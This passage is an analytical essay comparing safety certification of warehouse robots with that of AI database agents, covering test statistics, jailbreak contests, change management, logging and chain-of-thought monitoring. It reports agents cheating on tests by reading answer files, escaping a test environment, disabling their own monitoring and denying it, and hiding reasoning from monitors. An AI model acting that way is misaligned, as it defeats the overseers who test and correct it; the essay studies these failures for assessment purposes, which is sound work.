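The figures for Anthropic's models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

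Differences this large help a company choose a model. It would need a very good reason to build its database agent on a model that cheats in half of all runs. But the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be due to chance.

A low average is also weak evidence about any particular job. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. If that scenario resembled the company's database, 20% would be the relevant figure. An agent that never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios might still cheat in up to 11% of *kinds* of task, by the same calculation as before. That calculation assumes the 25 are a random sample of the work agents do.

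A grader can miss cheating, too. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to search its test records for actions that break the rules. UK AISI checked this monitor against examples that people had identified, but still describes the monitor's results as lower bounds.

### Attackers choose their inputs

The 3/*n* rule applies to runs drawn at random, but an attacker chooses the input. If one sentence in a million makes the database agent merge the wrong records, a test with 5,000 random sentences will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds that sentence can put it in every comments box they have access to.

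Gray Swan also pays people to find such sentences. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). Attempts against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, succeeded 0.3% of the time. In an earlier contest with UK AISI, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%). The models, the targets and probably the attackers' skills changed between the contests, so the similar averages don't show that defences failed to improve.

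Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, broke any model, although participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. A company that hired one participant at random would have had a 74% chance of a clean report, and a company that hired five would still have had a 22% chance. Professional testers presumably do better than the average contestant, but a clean report may still depend more on the tester than on the agent.

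Retesting every three months helps because the testers can include newly published attacks. But an attack that appears the day after a test can work for nearly three months before the next one, a gap that the gateway's rule on tax numbers doesn't have.

### A change of wording

Rewording an agent's instructions can change its results a great deal, unlike repainting a robot, which doesn't change its stopping distance. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions. People or programs then audited each of the 1,518 runs.

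When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models looked up published solutions on the internet, and others read the answers from the test system's files. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated successfully, and cheating shifted from internet searches towards probing the test system.

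Four models cheated more under the stricter wording. These increases could be due to chance, since each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions, and one more run with cheating raises its rate by over four percentage points. The overall drop is much less likely to be due to chance, and it is large enough to matter for certification. A test result applies to the particular instructions used in the test, and employees write new instructions each time they describe a task to the database agent in a few sentences of their own. The tests should therefore use requests from many employees, including hurried and badly worded ones.

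The experiment also shows how much the measured cheating rate depends on the audit. Kouremetis cites an earlier check by NIST, the American standards institute, that found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from the same collection of puzzles. The models and conditions differed, but a buyer who sees a low cheating rate should ask how thoroughly the logs were checked.

### Agents that recognise a test

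A passed test shows much less if the system behaves better during tests than in normal use. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Engineers had written that program, so an inspector could find the trick by reading the code. A language model could behave this way without anyone having programmed it to, and inspecting the model can't yet reliably reveal the behaviour.

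Since 2025, AI developers have reported that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. More recent evidence comes from agents' actions. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models in Dreadnode's experiment that searched the test system for answers had evidently also worked out that they were being tested.

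A cybersecurity puzzle is easy to recognise, so these cases don't show that agents would recognise a realistic copy of a customer database. They also show agents behaving worse in a test, whereas the danger for certification is that agents behave better in tests than in real work. Even partial recognition would be enough to distort the results. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and makes no mistakes in those, but makes a forbidden merge in 2% of all other runs, including real work. It would fail about 10 of 5,000 tests, a rate of 0.2%, while its failure rate in real work would be 2%.

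Searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests helps only if the agent writes them down. It is better to test the agent during its real work. For the first few weeks, the company could have the agent propose merges in the live database without carrying any out, and have employees judge the proposals. Because the records, instructions and tools are real, there is little to show the agent that it is being tested, as long as neither its instructions nor the tools' replies mention the trial.

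The company can continue this testing after the agent starts making changes. Airport software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to check that staff are paying attention. Similarly, the company could add invented customers who share a name and birth date to the live table, and have the gateway discard any merge between them. The billing program would also have to skip these records. Convincing records are easy to invent because the agent sees only names, addresses, birth dates and tax numbers. If the agent merges none of 300 such pairs, it probably merges fewer than 1% of pairs like them, but this doesn't test the kinds of pairs that nobody thought to invent.

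## What a certificate covers, and when it stops being valid

A test result applies to the system the assessors tested, in the place where they tested it. Warehouses and databases keep changing afterward, so someone has to decide which changes are harmless and which require a new assessment.

### Three parts for three parties

The American R15.08 series divides this work among three parties. Part 1 is for the manufacturer, who designs the robot for a "specified operating environment" and documents that environment. According to ANSI, the manufacturer must also give the other two parties the information they need.

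Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that fits robots to a site. Robotics 24/7's *Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Standard Now Available, A3 Announces at Pittsburgh Conference* describes this work as integrating, configuring and customising a robot or a fleet. Part 3 is for the user. The Association for Advancing Automation published it on 23 April 2026 (A3, 2026), and its scope includes "management of change" for both the robot's application and its "current operating environment" (ANSI, 2026).

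The manufacturer's evidence holds for the specified environment. If the environment where the robot now works no longer fits that specification, the evidence doesn't apply, even if the robot works as well as it did when new.

### What the robot's CE mark leaves out

A CE mark on a mobile robot covers only the vehicle as supplied. The installed system also includes chargers, loading stations, the rest of the fleet and any "top module" mounted on the vehicle, such as a conveyor. Process Online's *Achieving a safe mobile robot installation* (2020), an article by the robot maker MiR, explains that whoever commissions the system must assess its risks, write its instructions and put a separate CE mark on it. A customer who installs the system takes on these duties.

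Testing is divided the same way. Pilz's *Safe operation of automated guided vehicle systems* describes an optional acceptance test at the manufacturer's factory and another at the customer's site, where Pilz assesses the vehicles together with their surroundings.

Suppose an integrator mounts a 200 kg conveyor on the pallet robot, raising the robot's loaded mass from 1,000 to 1,200 kg. With the same brakes, the robot slows at 0.83 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², and its braking distance grows from 1.125 m to 1.35 m. With the usual supplements, the protective field has to grow from 1.66 m to 1.91 m. If the conveyor also sticks out 15 cm on each side, a clearance of 0.5 m shrinks to 0.35 m, so an ordinary operating zone becomes an operating hazard zone. The vehicle's CE mark doesn't cover these changes to braking distance, protective field and clearance.

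A fleet can create hazards that no single robot creates. A robot 1 m wide driving down the middle of a 2.6 m aisle leaves 0.8 m on each side. Two such robots passing each other leave only 0.6 m in total, so a worker may have nowhere to stand. Both robots are working correctly. The solution is for the fleet's traffic software to make one wait outside the aisle.

### Managing change

Management of change means that people report an alteration before they make it, and someone checks which parts of the assessment it affects. These examples for the pallet robot follow from the earlier calculations:

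| Change | Effect | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| A new rack, 0.4 m deep, along one side of the aisle | Clearance on that side falls from 0.8 m to 0.4 m | The zone, its markings and the speed limit |
| A worn floor that reduces braking by 20% | The protective field must grow from 1.66 m to 1.97 m | Stopping distance and field length |
| An update to the route planner | The robot may take new routes | Whether every route lies in a suitable zone |
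| An update to the safety controller | The stop itself may work differently | Detection, braking and emergency stop |
| Temporary staff without training | People may not know how to behave near the robot | Training and access |

The planner update needs the least work because the planner is outside the safety chain. But the manufacturer still has to show that the update didn't change the safety settings. It can do this easily with a checksum, a short code calculated from all the settings. If the code matches the one in the assessor's report, the protective fields are almost certainly the same.

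Floor wear is harder to manage because nobody decides to make that change, so nobody reports it. With 20% less braking, the robot needs 1.68 m to stop, which is 2 cm more than its current protective field. A technician who regularly runs a stopping test and measures the gap between the robot and the test cylinder would see it shrink from 26 cm well before the robot touched the cylinder.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

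The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and repeals the Directive on the same day, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. Machinery that reaches the EU market before then must comply with the Directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). A robot sold in December 2026 therefore doesn't lose its conformity when the Regulation starts to apply.

The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery either to work in an enclosed, protected zone or to carry devices that detect people and obstacles. Where relevant, the machinery must also have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information about the machine and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate while that function is inactive.

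A software update can count as a "substantial modification", a term that covers digital as well as physical changes. According to Nemko Digital, part of a Norwegian testing group, a change can qualify if the original manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The legal definition also requires that the change make new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change counts as the manufacturer and must carry out a full conformity assessment and affix a new CE mark. A warehouse that installs its own software on a robot could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties.

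This gives manufacturers a reason to plan updates in advance, because a change they have foreseen and assessed is not a substantial modification. The Regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions installed after the sale, covering five years from each upload. An inspector can use the log to find out which version was running when an accident happened.

Manufacturers have asked for more time to meet some of the rules. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint industry paper, warns that companies may interpret some requirements differently because those requirements have to fit with other new laws. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, reports that a supporting standard is late and that industry wants the rules on tampering and parts of those on control systems postponed until 11 December 2027. The general start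 date had not changed by August 2026. That month, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, so that in principle a manufacturer needs only one conformity assessment.

### Developer, builder and deploying company

The Machinery Regulation doesn't apply to the database agent, but the three roles in R15.08 have rough counterparts in software:

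| Part of R15.08 | Robot | Agent | Main duties for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manufacturer | Model developer | State what the tests covered, disclose known failures, announce new versions |
| 2 | Integrator | Builder of the agent | Choose the tools, write the gateway's rules, test the whole agent |
| 3 | User | Deploying company | Restrict credentials, prepare the data, train staff, report changes |

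The first row is the weakest match. A robot comes with its own scanner and brakes, so Part 1 can require a working safety function. A model has nothing equivalent, because the builder supplies the gateway and the deploying company sets the database permissions. The builder must therefore take on much of what Part 1 requires of a manufacturer.

Model developers also keep more control after delivery. A company that uses a model over the internet may get a new version without doing anything, unless it has asked for a fixed one. Developers usually withdraw old versions eventually, so asking for a fixed version only postpones the change. The developer should at least give enough notice for a new test.

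Many companies will have two of these roles. If an employee connects a bought model to the customer database, the company has built an agent and has an integrator's duties, much like a MiR customer who does the installation. This work may take only an afternoon, so people at the company might not notice these new duties.

### Changes that would void an agent's certificate

Suppose an assessor has certified the database agent, including its gateway and permissions. Several ordinary changes would leave part of that certificate without support:

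| Change | Possible effect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Different mistakes in judging duplicates | Merge tests |
| New standing instructions | More or fewer shortcuts | Merge and cheating tests |
| A tool for sending email | Private data can leave the company | Hazard analysis, gateway tests and agent tests |
| Permission to read purchases | A leak would do more harm | Hazard analysis and zone table |
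| A billing program that starts mailing letters after address changes | An edit now reaches someone's home | Zone table |
| 50,000 records from a company takeover | Unfamiliar names, more missing tax numbers | Merge tests on a sample |

After a change of model version, the company can no longer rely on its tests of the model's judgment, but the evidence about the gateway is still valid. A new permission changes the limits on what the model can reach, so it invalidates the evidence about the gateway but not the tests of how well the model judges duplicates. A certificate should list these two kinds of evidence separately, so that the company has to renew only the part that a change affects.

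The email tool needs the most work because combining it with record search lets an agent leak records, which it couldn't do with either tool alone. Testing the email tool by itself would miss this risk.

Retesting after a new model version can take fairly little staff time. If employees judge 3,000 possible merges at a minute each, the first test takes 50 hours. The company can keep their answers, and a program can compare the next version's decisions with them. If the new version makes no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is again 0.1%, provided that the saved cases still resemble the agent's work and the developer hasn't trained the model on them.

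A new version with a similar error rate can still make different mistakes. The old version might have merged the records of twins, while the new one merges those of people whose names a clerk transliterated the same way. Employees who have learned to look for twins could miss the new mistakes, so the company should show them examples before the new version goes live.

A certificate should be tied to an agent's standing instructions, which stay the same between jobs, but not to individual requests. Stricter wording greatly reduced cheating in Kouremetis's experiment, so a new set of standing instructions calls for a new test. A certificate can't expire every time an employee types a request, so the tests have to cover a realistic range of requests.

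The builder can enforce much of this with a checksum of the model version, standing instructions, tool descriptions, permissions and gateway rules. If the checksum doesn't match the one on the certificate, the gateway blocks all changes to the database. The company still has to trust the developer's version label, since it can't inspect the model itself. The checksum also doesn't detect changes in the data or in other programs, which, like wear on the floor, happen without anyone editing the agent, so regular tests have to catch them.

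### NIST's work on agents

Nobody has yet written the equivalent of R15.08 for agents, but NIST has begun some of the groundwork. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (web page, February 2026) sets out three kinds of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry's own standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent identity and security.

The early results are mostly about identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. A later NIST blog post drew on public comments and concluded that many of the problems had troubled identity systems for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. This work matters for safety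 because if the database agent uses an employee's account, nobody can tell from the log which of them merged two records, or whether a certified agent was involved.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment after an incident, before the agent resumes work. That is a sensible trigger for reassessment, because an escape means that the earlier assessment missed something. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and remedies for them, with comments open until 18 December.

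None of these documents can be used to certify an agent because, like type A standards, they contain no test that a particular agent must pass. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which co-wrote the incident practices, are reporting informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the centre's independence.

### Auditors and embedded assessors

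Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. One purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

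The promises are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' own work. The dates are also in an odd order. A machinery assessor measures the machine against a standard that already exists, but here a company may hire its auditor a month before it has to have any minimum standards, and those standards are internal. An auditor could still find serious problems, but "passed the audit" could mean different things at different companies.

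Two of the six have let assessors work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

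These publication rights are valuable because they let outsiders report bad news. A test house normally reports to the robot maker that hired it, and the public sees only the certificate. But publication delays matter more for models than for robots, because a critical report is of little use to a company choosing a model if the developer has already replaced the one that was tested.

| Arrangement | What it mainly judges |
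|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent sold as a product, and its maker's controls |
| NIST's publications | Nothing directly, since they only give guidance |
| Auditors at the six companies | Model safety at one company |
| Embedded assessors | The developer's models and safety practices |
| Site acceptance test for robots | One installed system |

Only the robot test covers a particular installation. A good report on a model developer gives the database owner a reason to trust the model, but it can't show that an administrator left a password with broad access in the agent's folder.

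### Should every deployment have its own certificate?

The strongest reason to certify each deployment is that much of the danger comes from the site. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the risks of fixed industrial robots often come from how people use, reconfigure or maintain them. The same is true of agents, at least as much. For example, an agent that merges customer records by name and birth date could do much more damage at a company where many customers share names than at one where few do. A test on the vendor's sample data would not reveal that difference.

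The assessor time required and the pace of model updates are serious objections to certifying each deployment separately. Suppose a vendor sells its agent to 1,000 companies, and a full assessment takes one assessor six weeks. Assessing every deployment would take 6,000 weeks of work, or about 130 working years. If a new model version arrives every 13 weeks and each requires another six-week assessment, every deployment would also spend nearly half the year without a valid certificate.

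Standards committees are slower still. Part 1 of R15.08 came out in 2020, and users had to wait until 2026 for Part 3. If a standard for agents took this long and was written for particular models, nobody would still be using those models when it came out. Rules about permissions, gateways and records of changes should last longer, because they don't depend on how the model works.

The sensible compromise is to assess the product once and keep the site check short. An independent assessor would examine the agent and its gateway for the vendor. Each deploying company would then try every forbidden action with the agent's credentials, run the 12 gateway cases and judge a sample of 300 merges from its own records. Judging the merges takes five hours at a minute each, so the whole check might take two days. For 1,000 companies, that adds up to about nine working years of their own staff's time.

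A company in a hurry may skip self-assessment at the site. A signed declaration, like the one machinery makers have to produce, would make skipping it riskier. The declaration could name the person who ran the checks and include the checksum and test results. An insurer, or a customer whose records were wrongly merged, could then find out whether anyone had tested the agent that was actually running.

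## Physical observability: what robots have and software agents lack

A safety scanner holds no information about pallets, routes or the software that plans them. It measures distances in one flat plane and triggers a stop when something is too close. Yet this simple device can protect people from a robot whose route nobody can fully predict. The case for relying on it has five premises:

1. The main harm needs contact, so the distance between robot and person shrinks before anyone gets hurt.
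2. A sensor that is independent of the route planner can measure that distance.
3. Physics limits how much the distance can change between two readings.
4. The robot can't alter the reading.
5. When the sensor triggers a stop, the robot ends up in a safe state.

The first four conditions describe physical observability, which means that an independent sensor can detect danger in time by measuring a physical quantity. The fifth makes the measurement useful, because a warning does little good if stopping doesn't help. Where all five hold, an assessor can largely ignore the planner.

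### What a robot's scanner misses

None of the five holds for every accident, even in a warehouse. The robot maker MiR warns its customers about a whole series of exceptions:

| Danger | Why the scanner may not prevent it | MiR's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Driving over someone's foot | The protective field doesn't account for feet | Safety shoes |
| Hitting a ladder with someone on it | The fall causes the injury | No ladders or scaffolds where robots work |
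| Driving off a loading dock or down stairs | There is no object to detect | Physical barriers, such as bollards |
| Hitting a wall of glass or reflective material | The laser light passes through or bounces away | Barriers, or obstacles that the scanner can detect |
| Hitting an overhang or a low pallet | It is above or below the scanning plane | The same |
| An electrical fire | The harm needs no contact | Staff who know how to use a fire extinguisher |

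The ladder and the loading dock are exceptions to the first premise, because the harmful energy comes from a fall rather than from the robot's motion. An 80 kg worker who falls 2 m gains about 1,570 joules, more than the loaded pallet robot has at full speed. Slowing the robot makes it less likely to topple the ladder but doesn't reduce the energy of the fall. If the robot drives off a dock 1.2 m high, it gains about 11,800 joules as it falls, ten times its energy at full speed.

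Glass and overhangs cause measurement failures. A laser pulse passes through clear glass, and an angled mirror reflects it to something farther away, so the scanner measures the whole reflected path. Under a draft of the American rules for integrators that Pratt quoted, the integrator has to document limits on changes such as adding a mirror, a glass door or a very black surface after the robot enters service, because the safety sensors may no longer work properly. MiR's robots also carry 3D cameras and proximity sensors that may detect objects at other heights, but only the laser scanners are safety-rated.

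The third premise is true of the actual distance but not always of the measured one. If the robot drives at 1.5 m/s and a worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by only 12 cm during a 0.04 s scan. But a worker who steps out from behind a rack can be outside the protective field in one scan and a quarter of a metre from the robot in the next. The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 leaves this case out. A wider field wouldn't solve this problem. The robot needs 1.68 s to stop, and the worker covers 2.7 m in that time, so the field would have to reach that far on both sides. In an aisle 2.6 m wide, it would always contain the racks, and the robot would never move.

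Muting is the weak point in the fourth premise. The planner can't change what the scanner measures, but if the planner alone decided when the robot was docking, a wrong position estimate could turn off detection in an open aisle. Something the planner doesn't control, such as a sensor that reads a marker on the dock, should confirm that the robot has arrived. Stopping is usually a safe state, unless the robot loses its load or blocks an exit.

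These exceptions are serious, but most of them follow from the scanner's height, its use of light, or the robot's weight. MiR can therefore list them without knowing the customer's building, and the customer can walk through the building with the list and put up bollards. The scanner protects people from the most common danger in a place that someone has prepared. This claim is narrower than "the robot is safe", but an assessor can check it.

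### The same premises for a database agent

Unlike a moving one-tonne robot, an agent's tool call has no fixed capacity for harm. Suppose an agent deletes the record for customer 48,112. If the record is a leftover test entry, the deletion is routine. If the customer is suing the company and the record is the company's main evidence, the deletion could be ruinous. If the customer has asked the company to erase the data, keeping the record would be harmful. The database receives the same command in each case, so measuring the command alone can't distinguish them.

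Some software harms develop gradually enough to give warning. Disks fill and account balances fall over time, so an alarm at 90% works much like a robot's protective field. But a wrong merge gives no such gradual warning. The effects of software may also appear far away and much later, as when a stranger gets a bill in the mail three weeks afterward.

Harm can also build up over steps that look safe individually. Doshi and colleagues argue that the risk from agents lies less in individual tool calls than in how calls, data and circumstances combine. For example, the database agent might change a customer's email address, as it does dozens of times a day. An hour later, someone requests a password reset for that customer on the company's website, which emails a link to the new address. If the address was wrong, a stranger can now take over the account, though no single step would have looked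 dangerous to a monitor.

There are too many combinations to test them all. Four tools allow 4,096 sequences of six calls, and 200,000 customers form about 20 billion pairs that the agent could merge.

The second premise, independent measurement, holds better for software agents. A database can keep its own log of what the agent did, whatever the agent reports. But UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A log shows what the agent is doing very well, but judging whether it is working as intended requires someone to know what the company intended. A robot's scanner can take its measurements without that knowledge.

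Tool calls have no physical top speed. A gateway can impose one by counting records or holding changes in a queue, but the limit applies only to what the gateway controls. Once an email has left the company, it can reach everyone on a mailing list within seconds.

The fourth premise can fail outright. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent switched off alerts to the security team and another removed a monitoring integration and then denied it. Both had taken routine coding instructions as permission. A company can prevent much of this by keeping the monitor and its log on a computer the agent has no credentials for. It can't fully protect a monitor that relies on the agent's explanations, because a statement such as "these records clearly belong to the same person" is only as reliable as the agent that wrote it. A robot's laser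 scanner doesn't have this weakness, since a worker's leg reflects the light whatever the robot's planner does.

A halt may also leave a job half done, though the company can design many jobs so that it doesn't.

### What software allows and a warehouse does not

The comparison so far has been rather unfair to software. Developers can record nearly everything that happens when a software agent runs, and they can come close to rerunning a failure with one part changed to see whether it would still have happened. A warehouse can't record everything a robot and the people around it do, and nobody can rerun an accident to see whether better brakes would have prevented it.

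Logging is the most basic advantage. If every tool call passes through the gateway, the gateway can store each request, its result, and the old and new values. At 5 kilobytes per merge, a log of 10,000 merges takes up 50 megabytes, so there is little reason to leave anything out. Suppose a customer phones because she has received someone else's bill. An employee looks up the merge and finds that neither record had a tax number and that a colleague had approved the match on name and birth date. The employee then searches the log and finds 40 other merges approved on the same basis. The company can reverse the wrong ones before most of those customers notice. A warehouse may learn from a worker's injury how to prevent the next accident, but it can't undo accidents that have already happened.

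A log also allows replay. If someone proposes a new gateway rule, the company can apply it to last month's merges and count how many good ones it would have refused. Running the agent again on recorded inputs is harder. The model's choices are partly random, so one replay may not repeat the mistake and the company needs many. If the agent repeats a wrong merge in 10 of 200 replays, its error rate on that pair is probably between 2% and 9%. The company also needs a copy of the database as it was at the time, because the log has no results for searches the agent didn't originally make.

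The strongest argument for software is that a company can try the work on a copy first. Each morning it copies the live customer table, lets the agent do the day's merges on the copy, and has a program compare the results. Unlike the test copy, which contains invented customers, this one contains real customers and needs the same protection as the original. But it lets people find some harm before it happens. Merging duplicate records should never change the total that customers owe. If the total on the copy falls from €4,180,000 to €4,171,500, the agent has lost €8,500 of debt, and the company can discard the copy and start again. A warehouse can't copy its aisles and workers to test a robot this way. Engineers do use simulators, but simulated workers move only as their programmers expect, whereas the copied table contains every odd record in the real one.

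This check still doesn't find the wrong merge, because when the agent combines two strangers' records, the new record shows the sum of both debts and the total stays the same. The duplicate only gives an employee time to compare the records before the company applies the change.

A duplicate also covers only the company's own systems. Customers, banks and other companies' websites can't be copied, so the company must either cut the duplicate off from them or risk real effects. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests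 as they ran, and by October it was able to resume most of its testing. A sealed duplicate would have prevented the harm, but it would also have removed part of what the test was meant to measure.

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts, distinguishes auditing a model before use from monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Duplicates make an agent far easier to audit than a robot, and logs make its incidents far easier to investigate. Duplicates and logs help less with monitoring, which a robot's scanner does.

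A complete log restores independent measurement almost fully, and storing it out of the agent's reach restores protection against tampering. A queue limits how much can change between readings. Working on a duplicate provides a safe state, since the company can throw the duplicate away. Together, these measures restore four of the five premises for work that stays inside the company, far more than "software has no physics" would suggest. The remaining premise, the first, holds only where harm changes something a program can count, such as the total debt. For harm that depends on meaning, people would need some other early warning.

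### The agent's written reasoning

One candidate is the chain of thought, the text that many models write while they work through a problem. If an agent writes "these may be twins, but merging them will finish the job" before it merges two records, a monitor can pick up a warning that counting records could not provide. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers watch this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safeguards. They called it a new and fragile opportunity and accepted that some misbehaviour would still escape notice.

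Such a monitor would partly restore the first premise but weaken the fourth, because the model itself produces what the monitor reads. How much that matters depends on whether the model needs to write its reasoning down and whether it can control what it writes.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that the leading models had little control over their written reasoning. By November the company was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better, and models with some changes to their internal design, can do more without writing anything down. It also found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they do write. The researchers call these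 two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but they still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

In the blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered evidence for the same link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning. The post draws partly on what the AI companies have published, so it is not fully independent evidence.

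UK AISI's tests of new models before release provide similar evidence. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved competition problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier.

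An employee needs about a minute to decide whether two customer records match. That time isn't directly comparable with times for mathematics problems, but the gap between them is wide enough to suggest that a current model could make most merge decisions without writing any reasoning. A chain of thought that showed no problems would then be very weak evidence that the agent had considered the right things.

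The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. It tested models only under explicit instructions to do this, and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it, whereas switching on a robot's laser scanner does not make people harder to detect.

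However, some evidence supports monitoring. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs, their reasoning remained transparent, and that the evaluator METR found no sign that any had successfully tampered with it. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

UK AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, but training might reverse some of it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. The stage uses no monitor, which matters because a model trained against a monitor may learn to fool it. They tried the method on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped with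 models that had not been degraded. This is encouraging, but rewarding informative reasoning may not be enough once a model has no need to write its reasoning down.

For certification, a monitor that reads the chain of thought is best treated like any other language-model monitor, as an alarm that can only add caution. An assessor who gives any credit for this alarm has to retest it with each new model, because two versions can differ by as much as 6 minutes versus 40.

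### Quantities that a gateway can count

A company that can't measure harm can still measure things that often accompany it. Limits on these proxies work like a robot's speed limit. A breach doesn't prove that anyone is in danger, but it is easy to detect without understanding the agent.

| Quantity | What a limit can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money moved | A very large payment, or a flood of small ones | A new bank account number for a supplier, which diverts next month's payment |
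| Records changed | A command that affects the whole table | A change to one setting that every customer shares |
| Records read | An agent copying out the customer list | One address that reaches the wrong person |
| Permissions used | The first use of a permission the agent has never needed | A wrong merge, which uses the same permission as a correct one |
| Outside recipients | A mass mailing | One letter with the wrong contents |

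Money is the best of these because it has a common unit. The gateway should add up payments in both directions without netting them, since €10,000 out and €10,000 back would otherwise count as zero. But some of the costliest changes move no money when they happen, such as when an agent cancels a customer's debt or edits a supplier's bank details.

Counting changed records also fails when one record affects many customers. Suppose an employee asks the agent to give 10,000 customers a 5% discount, and the gateway allows only 100 changes per call. The agent finds that all of them belong to the same price group and edits the group's discount instead, which the gateway counts as one change. A good programmer might do the same, but if the group also contains 30,000 customers who shouldn't get the discount, the limit has missed a much bigger mistake than the one it was meant to prevent. A robot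 has no comparable way to get past a protective field. To catch such mistakes, the gateway would have to count the customers a change affects as well as the records it edits, which requires someone to trace how the tables depend on each other.

If a record of an agent's permission use shows that it has worked for a month without exporting a file, its first export is worth an employee's attention. The record also shows which permissions the agent doesn't need, so an administrator can remove them. But if an agent has one main job, the permissions it uses every day allow nearly all the harm it can do.

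The labels that Doshi and colleagues propose come closer to measuring meaning. Besides marking private data, the labels would record whether each tool can read, write or execute and whether anyone has verified its output. For a label such as "unsure", the gateway would ask a person. These questions have to stay rare, because people who get too many stop reading them. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but it would need some kind of certification for tools from strangers. Two facts that are harmless separately can also be private together, as when a customer's address and the dates on which she has paused her deliveries show when her house is empty.

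The company can use its log to estimate how much its proxies miss. For each past complaint that turned out to be justified, it checks whether any limit would have triggered before the harm occurred. If 8 of 40 such complaints came from bulk errors that a limit would have caught, and the other 32 each involved a single wrong record, the proxies would have caught 20%. The true share is probably lower, because customers can complain only about harm they have noticed.
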